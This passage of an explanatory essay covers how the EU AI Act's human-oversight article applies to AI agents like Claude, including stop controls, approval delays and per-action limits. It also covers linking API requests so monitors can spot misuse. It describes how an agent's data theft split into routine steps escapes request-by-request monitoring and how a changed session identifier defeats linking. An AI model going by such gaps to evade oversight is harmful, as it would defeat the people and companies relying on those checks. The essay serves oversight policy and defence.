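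These duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them. According to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the same months. The delay gives businesses more time to prepare, which they need partly because many of the technical standards are unfinished.

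### Would watching and stepping in satisfy it?

Watching an agent could satisfy Article 14, but only if the person watching can prevent harm. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish between controls that make a system wait for a person's response and controls that let it continue unless a person intervenes. A permission prompt is the first kind, and the Escape key, which interrupts Claude, is the second. Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 demands the second kind, and that the person overseeing the system must be prepared, able to monitor it consciously and in a position to reduce the risk substantially.

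By that standard, a developer who follows Claude's work and understands the code could count as an overseer, but her colleague who is at lunch could not, nor could someone who approves every prompt without reading it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that sending every action to a reviewer defeats the purpose of Article 14, though it accepts that this would meet the article's literal requirements. That concession is doubtful, because the text requires people to be able to oversee the system "effectively".

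A harder problem is that agents can act before a person has time to intervene. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticizes the article for assuming that people can understand an agent's behavior in real time and can halt or reverse its actions. If a hiring agent emails a rejection, pressing a stop button afterward doesn't bring the email back. Baum and Laux focus on whether a person can intervene before a decision takes effect. An employer could hold each rejection for a day so that someone has time to review it. Watching the agent would probably be enough when it edits a draft job advertisement.

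Another option is to limit the agent beforehand, for example by letting it rank applicants but not reject them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that such limits are compatible with Article 14. It adds that if reacting to an agent's behavior is not effective enough, providers would have to design their systems to support advance limits as well.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) interprets the article as requiring oversight that ranges from audits afterward to approval beforehand, depending on the action and on who in the organization has authority over it. It found no existing system for controlling agents as they run that could vary oversight in this way. If regulators interpret the article the same way, companies have until December 2027 to build one.

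### Connecting an agent's actions

Under any of these rules, someone has to check what agents are doing, but Anthropic can't reliably link API requests into sessions. Suppose one request leads an agent to open a list of customers' addresses, another to compress the file and a third to upload it to an outside server. Each step could be routine, so someone who sees the requests separately could miss that together they look like theft.

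A request often includes the earlier conversation, which can help link it to earlier requests. But a customer's software may shorten that history or divide the job among subagents that each have a separate conversation. It may also send some steps to another company's model, in which case Anthropic never sees them. In its February recommendations, Anthropic called for research across the industry on ways to link requests while protecting privacy.

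*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) assesses three ways to make agents easier to follow: identifiers that show which agent is involved, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. An identifier can cover everything an agent does, including its use of outside tools, whereas a watermark marks only the text, images or audio a model produces. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) recommends that governments support standards for identifiers. People could also use these identifiers to learn that they are dealing with an agent and which developer is accountable for it.

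A customer's software could attach the same random number to every request in a run, which would let Anthropic link the requests without learning the user's name. This might solve much of Anthropic's problem, but it would work only for customers who cooperated, because a thief could change the number at every step.

Linked records also reveal more about people than isolated ones. A single request about a drug's side effects reveals little, but a log might show that the same user then looked up the rules on sick leave and drafted a letter to her employer, which together suggest that she is ill. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* points out that a log kept to protect sensitive data ends up containing that data. *Visibility into AI Agents* also considers how logs could concentrate power, since whoever holds the logs of many companies' agents could learn a lot about their business.

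Customers could keep the logs themselves and hand over the relevant part after an incident, but then Anthropic and regulators would get less early warning. Researchers have also protected privacy by studying agents on test tasks, which can't show how people use them in practice.

Stein proposes that regulators monitor the tools that developers publish for agents, using financial transactions as an example. This intrudes little on privacy because the tools are already public. A financial regulator could see early that agents were gaining new ways to move money, but would still need access to logs to find out whether agents had moved any.
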